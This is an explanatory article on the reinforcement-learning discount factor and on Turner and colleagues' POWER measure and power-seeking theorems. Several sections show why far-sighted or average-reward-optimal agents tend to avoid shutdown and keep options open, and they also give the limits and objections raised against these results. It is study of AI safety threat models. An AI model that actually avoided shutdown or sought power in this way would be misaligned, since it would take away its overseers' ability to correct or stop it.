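# How the discount factor affects myopia, far-sightedness and power-seeking in learned agents

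## What the discount factor is and what it controls

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that designers assign to events, such as a point for a goal scored or a penalty for a collision. Because actions have consequences at many times, the designers must also decide how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. They set this with the discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The training objective multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay.

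AI safety researchers study the discount factor because it affects whether an agent benefits from much of the behaviour that worries them. Gathering resources, keeping options open, avoiding shutdown and gaining influence over people usually bring an agent little immediate reward, so their value to the agent depends on how much it counts future reward.

### States, policies and the discounted return

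The standard model is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps, and at each step the environment is in some state. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted return is

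Σ γ^t r_t = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after three steps adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the discounted return. The value of a policy in a state is the average discounted return it yields from that state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

When γ = 0, only the first term is left, so the optimal policy is myopic and maximizes immediate reward alone. When γ is close to 1, the optimal policy is far-sighted. For this reason, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) leave γ as a variable in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and their measure of how much power a state gives an agent depends on γ.

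Not every task needs discounting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes tasks that last a fixed number of steps, tasks that end when the agent reaches a terminal state, and tasks that go on indefinitely. The rewards in an endless task can add up to infinity, so designers either discount the rewards or score the agent by its average reward per step.

### How far ahead a given γ reaches

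Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With discount factor γ, its discounted return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, the number of undiscounted steps that would give the same total reward. The half-life, ln 2/(−ln γ), is the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. For γ near 1, the half-life is about 0.69 times the effective horizon.

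| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Effective horizon if a step lasts 0.1 seconds | Effective horizon if a step lasts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 1 second | 10 days |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 10 seconds | 100 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 100 seconds | 2.7 years |

The last two columns differ so much because γ applies per step, not per unit of time. For example, OpenAI Five was trained to play the video game Dota 2. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), its γ was 1 − 1/6300, and 16 steps took 2.1 seconds of game time. Its effective horizon of 6,300 steps was therefore about 14 minutes. For an agent that acts once a day, the same γ would give a horizon of over 17 years.

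Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. The share of the total weight that lies more than n steps away is γ^n, so with γ = 0.99 about 37% of the weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more generally as the number of steps that holds all but a chosen share ε of the weight, which is log ε/log γ rounded up. For ε = 1% and γ = 0.99, that is 459 steps. A large enough reward can matter even beyond that point. With the same γ, a reward of 1,000 that is 500 steps away has a present value of about 6.6, so it outweighs an immediate reward of 5.

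### Three readings of the discount factor

People use the same formula but interpret γ differently. In economics, γ describes a preference of the person choosing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this interpretation to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived a single constant factor from the assumptions that people care about relative delays rather than calendar dates and that they want a given reward sooner.

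γ can also stand for a fact about the world, namely the risk that the process stops. Suppose that at every step there is a probability 1−γ that the episode ends and no more rewards arrive. The chance that it is still running after t steps is γ^t, so an agent that does not discount at all can expect γ^t r_t from a reward due at step t. Summed over all steps, this is exactly the discounted return. With γ = 0.99 the agent faces a 1% risk per step and can expect to collect 100 rewards, which is again the effective horizon. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, write the same relation as γ = e^(−λ), where λ is the hazard rate. They also note how much it assumes: the hazard has to be constant and known, and uncertainty about it leads to discount rates that decline with delay. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and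 discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, add another limit. A single γ makes the risk the same in every state and after every action, so it fits badly where the agent's own conduct affects whether someone switches it off.

Often, though, engineers use γ because it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and makes value estimates converge. Each round of the standard update shrinks the largest gap between any two candidate estimates to at most γ times its former size. After ten rounds, at most 35% of the gap remains at γ = 0.9, but up to 99% may remain at γ = 0.999. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a lower γ also reduces the random variation in the estimates from which an agent learns, but introduces a systematic error. They call a discount factor used for these reasons artificial, because it belongs to the solution method and not to the task.

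The optimal policy depends on the value of γ, whatever the reason for choosing it. An engineer may lower γ from 0.999 to 0.99 only to stabilize training, but the new optimal policy is the one that suits an impatient agent, or an agent ten times as likely to die at each step.

### Two meanings of "discount rate"

Many AI papers, including Turner and colleagues' paper, call γ itself the "discount rate". Economists use the term for how fast value falls with delay, which is r in γ = e^(−r). *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) uses a close variant, ρ in γ = 1/(1+ρ), and calls it the interest rate. For γ = 0.99, r and ρ are both about 0.01.

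A high discount rate means patience in those AI papers but impatience in economics. For each step of delay, a reward keeps 95% of its value if γ = 0.95 but 39% if r = 0.95 per step. Calling γ the discount factor and r the discount rate removes the ambiguity.

A discount rate also needs a unit of time. For an agent that acts once a day, an economist's 3% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.99992. For an agent that acts once a second, γ = 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of roughly 32 million per cent a year. An agent whose γ makes it look far-sighted in a video game can therefore be extremely impatient by the standards of human planning.

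### Walk or stay

For example, γ changes what an agent should do when it can either stay where it is and collect a reward of 1 per step forever, or walk for k steps with no reward and then collect 2 per step forever.

Staying is worth 1/(1−γ). Walking is worth 2γ^k/(1−γ), because the rewards of 2 start k steps late. Walking is therefore better when γ^k > 1/2. For a walk of 10 steps, γ must exceed about 0.933, and for a walk of 100 steps, about 0.993. The agent should walk exactly when the walk is shorter than the half-life of its rewards.

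| γ | Value of staying | Value of a 10-step walk | Value of a 100-step walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 181 | 73 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,980 | 1,810 |

As γ rises past the threshold, the optimal agent switches abruptly from never setting out to setting out at once. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example, a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. It concludes that, for the usual algorithms, γ is more than a tuning parameter, because changing it changes the problem the agent is solving.

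### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Some researchers prefer to drop γ and maximise average reward, which is a policy's long-run reward per step. Staying has an average reward of 1 and walking to the better spot has an average of 2, however long the walk, because a finite number of steps without reward doesn't change the long-run average. An agent that maximises average reward would therefore walk a million steps to reach the better spot.

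As γ approaches 1, the discounted value multiplied by 1−γ approaches the average reward. In the example, staying gives 1 and walking gives 2γ^k, which tends to 2. Naik and colleagues recommend average reward for tasks that never end. They object to discounting because a neural network cannot represent every possible policy, and the policy that is best in every state may be one it cannot represent. Among the policies it can represent, one may be better from some states and another from others, so "the best available policy" has no clear meaning. One could rank policies by their average discounted value, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. But this average equals the average reward divided by 1−γ, so it ranks policies in the same order whatever γ is.

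The drawback of average reward is that nothing temporary affects it. Suppose two paths lead to the better spot, one of 10 steps and one of 100. Both have an average reward of 2, so they rank equally under this criterion. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the criterion fails altogether in tasks that end, because the endless zeros after the end give every policy an average of 0.

The mathematician David Blackwell introduced a stricter criterion in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ above some threshold below 1. In the two-path example, the Blackwell-optimal policy takes the short path, and the threshold is 0.933. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward, without wasting steps on the way.

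Such a threshold exists in every environment with finitely many states and actions. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives the argument. The value of a fixed policy solves a system of linear equations in which γ appears as a coefficient, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many points. In walk-or-stay, the difference is (2γ^k − 1)/(1−γ), which is zero only at the switch. A finite environment has only finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state, and for each γ at least one of them is optimal. The values of these policies therefore cross at only finitely many points. Between the last crossing and γ = 1, their ranking doesn't change, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal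 as γ approaches 1.

The argument holds only in finite environments. It fails, for example, in an endless corridor where an agent that stops after k steps collects a reward of 2 − 1/k per step from then on. The best place to stop is after 7 steps with γ = 0.99 and after 71 steps with γ = 0.9999. This point keeps moving farther away as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for every γ near 1.

Even where the threshold exists, it can lie very close to 1. In walk-or-stay, the effective horizon has to be only about 1.44 times the length of the walk. But Allamigeon and colleagues cite earlier constructions with random transitions and n states in which it has to be on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, or about a million steps for 60 states. Naik and colleagues add that the threshold depends on details of the environment that a learning agent does not know in advance. A fixed set of short tasks is easier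 to handle. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to language models that work through reasoning problems. Each problem has its own threshold below 1, and for a finite collection any γ above the largest threshold will do. Whether a γ of 0.99 or 0.999 is far-sighted or short-sighted therefore depends on how long the consequences take to arrive.

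### Four things that can look like a time horizon

Several things can make an agent act as if only the near future mattered, including γ and the length of an episode, which is one bounded run of a task. Rewards after the episode ends do not count at all. In walk-or-stay with γ = 1 and an episode of T steps, staying earns T and walking earns 2(T−k), so walking is better only if T is more than 2k. If the walk takes 100 steps and the episode lasts 150, an agent should stay put even if it does not discount at all.

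The discount factor and the episode length also interact. A theorem in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that γ doesn't affect which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length and the only reward is for success at the very end, because γ then scales every policy's return by the same factor. If success ends the episode early, γ matters again. For example, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time at step 100 has a higher return than one that succeeds 80% of the time at step 10 if γ is 1 or 0.999. If γ is 0.99, the faster policy has the higher return, 0.72 compared with 0.33. Some engineers base the discount factor on the episode length. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on fast learning methods, sets the effective horizon to a fifth of the episode length, within limits of 20 and 200 steps.

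The optimization horizon is the number of steps over which the training algorithm passes reward back to earlier actions. If the algorithm credits each action only with the ten rewards that follow it, the first move in a 100-step walk to a reward gets no credit, and the agent learns to stay where it is even if the objective has γ = 0.9999. Many algorithms get around this limit by adding an estimate of the value of the state at the end of the ten-step window, which carries information about later rewards back to earlier actions. Some windows in a training system do not limit how far reward is passed back. OpenAI Five was trained by running the learning signal back through only 16 steps of the network's memory, about 2 seconds, yet it learned to play games that lasted 40 minutes on average.

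Finally, learned time preference is how the trained system trades earlier outcomes against later ones. γ influences this preference through training but does not fully determine it. Two agents trained on 10-step walks, one with γ = 0.95 and the other with γ = 0.999, will both learn to walk if training succeeds, because both values are above 0.933. Watching them on these walks would not reveal which is which. On a 100-step walk, the optimal policy is to stay with γ = 0.95 and to go with γ = 0.999. But neither agent was trained on 100-step walks, so none of its rewards depended on what it would do there. Its behaviour on the longer walk depends on how its network generalises, which can only be found out by testing.

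## How patience changes which situations give an agent power

Turner and colleagues observe that money helps with almost any goal and that being locked in a room hinders almost any goal. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, POWER, assigns a number to each state of an environment. This number depends on the discount factor γ, because an option that takes a thousand steps to reach is worth little to an agent that places almost no value on distant rewards.

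### Building the measure

The definition starts from optimal value. Let R be a reward function, which gives every state a reward. The optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted return that any policy can achieve from state s, so it measures how well an agent in s can do at the goal R describes. To cover many goals, Turner and colleagues draw R from a probability distribution and average the optimal values. The agent uses the best policy for each reward function, so a state with many options scores well when different goals can use different options.

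This average has two defects as a measure of power. It includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, which no choice of the agent can affect. Subtracting R(s) removes it. The average also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, simply because more future rewards count. After the subtraction, the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ). Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. The result is

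POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E stands for the average over reward functions. POWER is thus a weighted average of the rewards that an optimal agent collects from the next step onwards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, whatever the value of γ.

An older measure, empowerment, has no discount factor. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states that an agent can reach in n steps. This requires choosing n, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as n grows. POWER covers all delays at once and converges as γ approaches 1.

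### A dead end and two pairs of states

A small example from the same paper shows what γ does. The reward of each state is an independent random number, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. One such number averages 1/2, and the higher of two averages 2/3. The agent may start in one of three places:

- The dead end is a single state that the agent can never leave.
- The middle state has one neighbour. The agent can stay in the middle state for as long as it likes, but after each visit to the neighbour it must come straight back.
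- The best state also has one neighbour, and the agent can stay in either of the two or move between them.

In the dead end, the agent receives the same reward at every step, so POWER is 1/2 regardless of γ. From the best state, the agent can spend every later step in whichever of the two states has the higher reward, so POWER is 2/3, also regardless of γ.

From the middle state, the optimal agent stays put if that state has the higher reward. Otherwise it visits the neighbour on odd steps and returns on even steps. In both cases it collects the higher reward on odd steps, which averages 2/3, and the middle state's reward on even steps, which averages 1/2. Odd steps get 1/(1+γ) of the total discount weight and even steps get γ/(1+γ), so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ).

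| γ | Dead end | Middle state | Best state | Best minus middle, in POWER | Best minus middle, in discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.667 | 0.056 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 | 0.079 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.584 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 8.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 83 |

A myopic agent has no reason to prefer the best state to the middle state, because only step 1 matters to it and both states offer a choice between two rewards on that step. The middle state is worse because the agent cannot remain at the neighbour, which first reduces its reward on step 2. The gap between the two states grows as γ gives more weight to step 2 and later steps.

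The gap in POWER levels off at 1/12 because POWER is an average per step. The agent maximises discounted return, and there the gap keeps growing with the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, starting in the best state rather than the middle state adds 8.2 to the average return, more than eight times the largest possible reward for a single step. At γ = 0.5, it adds only 0.06. A patient agent therefore has reason to give up far more immediate reward to avoid a lasting loss of options.

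### Short-term and long-term POWER

Turner and colleagues say that, for a given state and γ, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with higher expected POWER. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that raising γ can reverse which of two actions seeks more POWER.

In the thesis example, an agent can stay where it is, go up or go down. Going down leads to a state with more immediate successors, and going up leads to one with more long-run possibilities. When γ is close to 0, going down seeks the most POWER, because POWER at γ = 0 is the expected reward of the best next step. When γ is close to 1, going up seeks more POWER than going down. Turner suggests that greedy optimal policies might therefore tend to accumulate short-term POWER, and Blackwell-optimal policies long-term POWER.

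Suppose one door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent can settle permanently in any of them. A second door leads to a corridor, where the agent must walk ten steps to reach a hall with nine such rooms. With uniform rewards, the best of three rooms averages 3/4 and the best of nine averages 9/10. POWER behind the first door is therefore 0.75 at every γ. Behind the second door, the thesis's formula for the effect of delay gives 0.5 + 0.4γ^10, because the agent collects only average rewards during the walk. That is 0.64 at γ = 0.9 and 0.86 at γ = 0.99, and the two doors are equal at a γ of about 0.954. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore seeks more POWER by taking the second door, while an agent with γ = 0.9 does so by taking the first.

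Optimal agents don't hold on to POWER for its own sake. When the agent in this example settles in its preferred room, it gives up the other eight, and its POWER drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Turner compares this to a consumer who earns money to spend it.

In the limit γ = 1, no action can raise the agent's expected POWER, because anything it could reach after a move is already reachable from its current state, and the extra step doesn't reduce long-run average reward. When γ is below 1, the agent can gain POWER by moving closer to good options. At γ = 0.99, for example, walking the length of the corridor raises POWER from 0.86 to 0.9.

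Turner also states that the ranking of states by POWER stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. The proof relies on a bound on how fast POWER can change with γ, but that is not enough by itself, because two curves that satisfy such a bound can still cross infinitely often. If there are only finitely many possible reward functions, the polynomial argument used for Blackwell optimality does prove the result.

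### POWER in a maze

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo computed POWER in gridworlds, which are small grids of square cells where the agent can move to an adjacent open cell or stay put at each step. They generated many random reward functions, drawing each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each reward function, they found the optimal values by value iteration, which updates value estimates repeatedly until they settle. They then applied the POWER formula and averaged the results across reward functions. The results therefore describe optimal play, not what an agent would learn by trial and error.

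This kind of sampling is practical even in large environments. About 18,400 reward functions are enough to estimate a state's POWER to within 0.01 with 95% probability, regardless of the number of states, according to a bound in Turner's thesis.

When γ was 0.01, an agent in a maze had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. All junctions had roughly the same POWER, wherever they were in the maze. The formula for γ = 0 explains this pattern. An agent at a dead end has two choices for its next step, counting staying in place, so its POWER is 2/3. In a corridor it has three choices and a POWER of 3/4, and at a three-way junction it has four choices and a POWER of 4/5.

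At γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated around a few cells near the centre of the maze. Harris compares two junctions that offer the same number of immediate moves. From one, the agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the bottom right of the maze, while from the other it can reach any cell in at most 7. This difference hardly matters at γ = 0.01 but does at γ = 0.99. When Harris and Suo raised γ gradually from 0.01 to 0.99, the peaks in POWER moved from the many local junctions to the few central cells. They found the same pattern when they compared γ = 0.1 with γ = 0.99 in an irregular gridworld of 220 cells.

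Harris takes this as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete for the same few positions, but adds that experiments with a single agent cannot show whether they would. The maps also make the central cells look more important than they are. In the animation, the colours run from the lowest to the highest POWER at each γ, so even a small difference stands out. Turner and colleagues prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of two states differs by at most 1−γ if an agent can move from either state to the other in one step. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can therefore differ by at most 0.01, and cells ten steps apart by at most 0.1.

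As γ approaches 1, differences in POWER between cells disappear if the agent can get from any cell to any other. In the 220-cell gridworld, the POWER of every cell then approaches 220/221, or about 0.995, because the agent can walk to the best cell and stay there forever. A central position saves steps, but a very patient agent loses little by taking a few more. For such an agent, large differences in POWER come from moves it cannot undo, such as entering a dead end.

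Harris also notes that POWER increases with γ in these gridworlds. This is because the agent can stay in any cell, so it never has to leave a good one. In the three-state example, however, the middle state's POWER falls as γ rises, because the agent cannot stay at the neighbour.

### Limits of the measure

All the numbers so far depend on rewards being uniform and independent. If the dead end were the only state with a reward, it would have the highest POWER of all. Turner and colleagues' theorems therefore compare states across all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states.

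The result also depends on how designers divide the world into states. Suppose they describe the dead end as nine interchangeable cells among which the agent can move freely. With uniformly distributed rewards, the dead end's POWER rises from 1/2 to 9/10, although nothing in the world has changed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) bases an objection to the theorems on this kind of redescription.

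POWER also assumes that the agent plays optimally. Some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues give the example of a state with an astronomical number of actions, where one action leads to a first outcome, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. With uniform rewards and three permanent outcomes, the state has a POWER of 3/4. An agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice the state's value to that agent is only 1/2. A state with two outcomes that are easy to find, and a POWER of 2/3, would be better for the agent.

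Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant of their power measure that uses the policy the agent would actually find for each goal. By this measure, an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better state. Patience does not give an agent the ability to find good policies. For example, an agent with γ = 0.999 values distant rewards highly but may be unable to plan more than a few steps ahead.

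High POWER also does not imply control over other people. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents. Thorstad argues that an agent with more POWER is just better able to achieve its goals, which might be to drink green tea, save the whales or benefit humanity. We would need further assumptions about what such an agent wants to conclude that it would disempower people.

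Having fewer options can even be an advantage when other agents are involved. A reader of Harris's work gave the example of a used car for which buyer and seller would both accept any price from $5,000 to $10,000. If the buyer makes a binding public promise to pay no more than $5,000, they have fewer options but get the better deal. Harris replied that something similar had appeared in experiments with two agents. Once the agents were far-sighted enough, it was valuable for one to be able to trap the other in a dead-end corridor, although doing so meant standing at the mouth of the corridor and giving up some of its own options. In that case, keeping its own options open was worth more than trapping the other agent.

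## Which power-seeking theorems depend on far-sightedness

POWER depends on the rewards an agent might have, so Turner and colleagues ask what is optimal for "most" reward functions, in a sense that doesn't require a probability distribution over rewards. Some of their results hold for every discount factor, but others, including the one that covers shutdown most broadly, hold only for an agent that maximises average reward.

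### What "most reward functions" means

Take any reward function and rearrange which states get which rewards. All the reward functions that result, including the original, form its orbit. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, work through an example from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or go right, where he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that only the final outcome counts and that the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0. The orbit has six members:

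| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six reward functions favour staying alive, and the same ratio holds for any three different reward values. If death has the highest reward, swapping its reward with either cherry's or apple's produces a function that favours staying alive. Each function that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour staying alive.

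Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions favour option B over option A" to mean that, in every orbit, at least as many functions strictly favour B as strictly favour A. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows a tie. The stronger versions of their theorems add that, in at least one orbit, more functions strictly favour B than strictly favour A.

### Results that hold at every discount factor

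Suppose an agent must choose between two routes. The left route leads through a hall and then a passage to a final room, where the agent stays forever. The right route leads through a different hall and then either of two passages to a different final room.

Any reward function that makes the left route better can be turned into one that favours the right route by swapping the rewards of the two halls, those of the two final rooms, and those of the left passage and the first right passage. After the swap, the right route offers everything the left route offered before, while the left route offers only what the right route offered through its first passage, which was worse. Different starting functions give different results, so the functions that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right in any orbit.

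This argument works for any γ, because the swap exchanges states that the agent reaches at the same time. Turner and colleagues generalise it by describing each policy by the discounted number of times it visits each state. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping pairs of states turns every list of visits in the second set into a list in the first. They prove that a state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions (Proposition 6.6). They extend this to actions by proving that if the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, the first action tends to seek more POWER and to be optimal (Proposition 6.9). The POWER claim requires that the agent can't return to its starting state after the second action, and the optimality claim requires that no third action leads to the states in question.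 Both propositions hold for every γ from 0 to 1.

The strict versions cover only values of γ strictly between 0 and 1, because the right route's extra passage can make a difference only in that range. If every state has a different reward, exactly half of the orbit favours each route at γ = 0, where only the halls matter. The split is the same when the agent maximises average reward, because then only the final rooms matter. For γ between 0 and 1, if one state has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the better route is the one containing the reward. The right route has four states and the left has three, so the majority favouring the right is only four to three.

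POWER behaves similarly in the previous section's example, where the middle state and the best state had equal POWER at γ = 0 and different POWER at every higher γ. Thorstad summarises the strict version as if it also held at the endpoints, but these two states are a counterexample at γ = 0.

Turner and colleagues say the symmetries these propositions need are hard to satisfy, but the propositions do cover some forms of shutdown. If an agent can either shut down or move to another state and stay there, the second option contains a copy of the first, and avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal at every γ. If the agent has to pass through other states before it can settle anywhere, the timing no longer matches, and the result may depend on γ.

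### Results that need average reward

The blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal presentation of the theory, gives an example. An agent can take candy and keep it forever, or it can wait one step and then choose between chocolate and a hug, either of which also lasts forever. The reward from candy starts one step earlier, so neither of the later options is a copy of it.

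Waiting is better than taking the candy when (1−γ)w + γm > c, where c is the reward for candy, w is the reward for waiting and m is the higher of the other two rewards. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and the table shows how many of these make waiting optimal, with the starting state's reward held fixed.

| Rewards | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 |
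|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 0, 8, 9.5, 10 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 0, 8, 9.99, 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 16 |

When γ is high enough, 16 of the 24 favour waiting, because two of the three permanent outcomes require it. At lower γ, a majority can favour the candy if several rewards are nearly as good as the best one, because an impatient agent then gains little by holding out for the best. In a related example from the post, with rewards skewed this way, about 91% of reward functions favour going straight to a dead end.

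Turner and colleagues' second group of results avoids this problem by using average reward, which temporary rewards do not affect. Only the long-run pattern that the agent settles into matters, such as remaining in one state or going round a cycle. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of such patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set. The theorem also requires that the patterns in the two sets share no states with any pattern outside them that is optimal for some reward function.

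Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could remain forever. If there is at least one other such state, policies that maximise average reward tend not to end up in the first one, and the tendency is strict if there are at least two others. An agent may still pass through the state, just as a robot may cross the centre of a room even if it tends not to stay there. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so tending not to end up in one means tending to avoid it altogether. Designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such environments, policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

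These results cover more environments than the first group because they don't require the routes to the long-run patterns to match. In Pac-Man, an immediate death leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive gives access to thousands of other long-run patterns, which take very different numbers of steps to reach. The post works through a similar case in noughts and crosses, where the agent remains in the final position after the game ends. Five moves end the game at once, and a sixth keeps five other final positions reachable. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed and the agent is very patient, the sixth move has a 50% chance of being optimal, and each of the others has a 10% chance.

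### How close to 1 is close enough

Real agents usually have a γ below 1, so it matters whether the second group of results carries over. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, even at γ = 1. So if an action seeks strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 for a given reward distribution, it also does for every γ close enough to 1. This result concerns POWER rather than optimality, and they leave the connection between the two for future work.

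In a finite environment, the argument for Blackwell optimality shows that each reward function has a threshold for γ above which the optimal policies also maximise average reward. An orbit contains finitely many reward functions, so one threshold covers the whole orbit. But that threshold depends on the rewards and the length of the wait. In the last row of the table, waiting has a strict majority only when γ is above 0.995. If the reward of 9.99 were 9.9999, γ would have to exceed 0.99995. A designer therefore can't infer from the theorems whether an agent with γ = 0.99 will tend to avoid shutdown.

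The theorems also don't show that far-sighted agents accumulate resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who reviewed the blog post, pointed out, and Turner agreed, that their model treats the whole world as a single state with no parts, which makes it hard to express what a resource is or which parts of the world an agent controls.

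### When gaining POWER is a detour

Even a far-sighted agent doesn't always do best by seeking POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniformly distributed rewards in which one action leads to a state whose POWER approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1, and another leads to a state whose POWER approaches 2/3. Yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

These numbers come from a layout in which the first action leads to a lounge, where the agent can stay forever or go on to a junction. The second action leads straight to the junction, which leads to two permanent rooms. The lounge has more POWER than the junction because it keeps three permanent outcomes open instead of two. But the lounge is the best of the three for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, the agent wants one of the two rooms, and going through the lounge delays it by a step.

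POWER is an average over reward functions, so a large gain for a few can outweigh small losses for many, whereas counting reward functions ignores the size of gains and losses. The two measures agree at a fork where the actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. There, the action that leads to the larger set tends both to seek POWER and to maximise average reward. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be common where actions are irreversible.

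### From optimal policies to trained agents

All these results describe optimal policies, and trained agents are rarely optimal. In a note added in May 2023, Turner raised a more basic objection, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in reinforcement learning.

The training algorithm uses reward to reinforce whatever in the network produced the rewarded behaviour, but the resulting agent won't necessarily try to obtain reward, especially in situations unlike those in training. Similarly, an agent trained with a given γ won't necessarily discount the future at that rate. The theorems concern the agent's learned time preference, so the training γ alone doesn't establish which of them describe the agent. This concern applies less to a system that explicitly plans to maximise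 a known reward function with a known γ.

Turner and Tadepalli's paper, published before this note, dropped the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and leads to an outcome with some probability. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to another set B if there is a permutation that turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as favour A. The proof is the counting argument from the Pac-Man example, where n was 2.

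A retargetable procedure doesn't have to be intelligent. Suppose its setting is a number from 1 to 6, and it chooses death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice from death to survival, so five settings lead to survival and one leads to death. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because changing its setting never changes its choice.

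γ does not appear in the theorem, but the agent's horizon affects which outcomes a procedure can be retargeted towards. Turner and Tadepalli show this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player starts on a platform above a ladder and has five actions, including climbing down. If an agent chooses its first action to maximise immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other actions as favour climbing down. If the agent will die unless it climbs down, most reward functions therefore lead this myopic agent to its death.

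The result changes if the reward depends on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the agent leaves the first room than if it stays, because it can collect more items and reach more places. An agent that maximises this reward therefore tends to leave the room. The counting argument favours survival or more options only if the agent's choices respond to rewards for later outcomes.

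Learning algorithms also have to respond to changes in reward in practice, not just in theory. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room, whatever reward it gets for items. A better algorithm might explore the first four rooms. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, swapping the two rewards will send it after the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable, since an algorithm is more useful if people can direct it to many different tasks.

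Instead of assuming that agents are optimal, the new theorem assumes that swapping rewards would swap the behaviour that training produces. Reward is an input to training here, and the agent doesn't have to want it. Researchers could test this assumption for a particular algorithm. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that highly capable agents will pursue internal goals that vary with the reward used in training, but they don't prove it.

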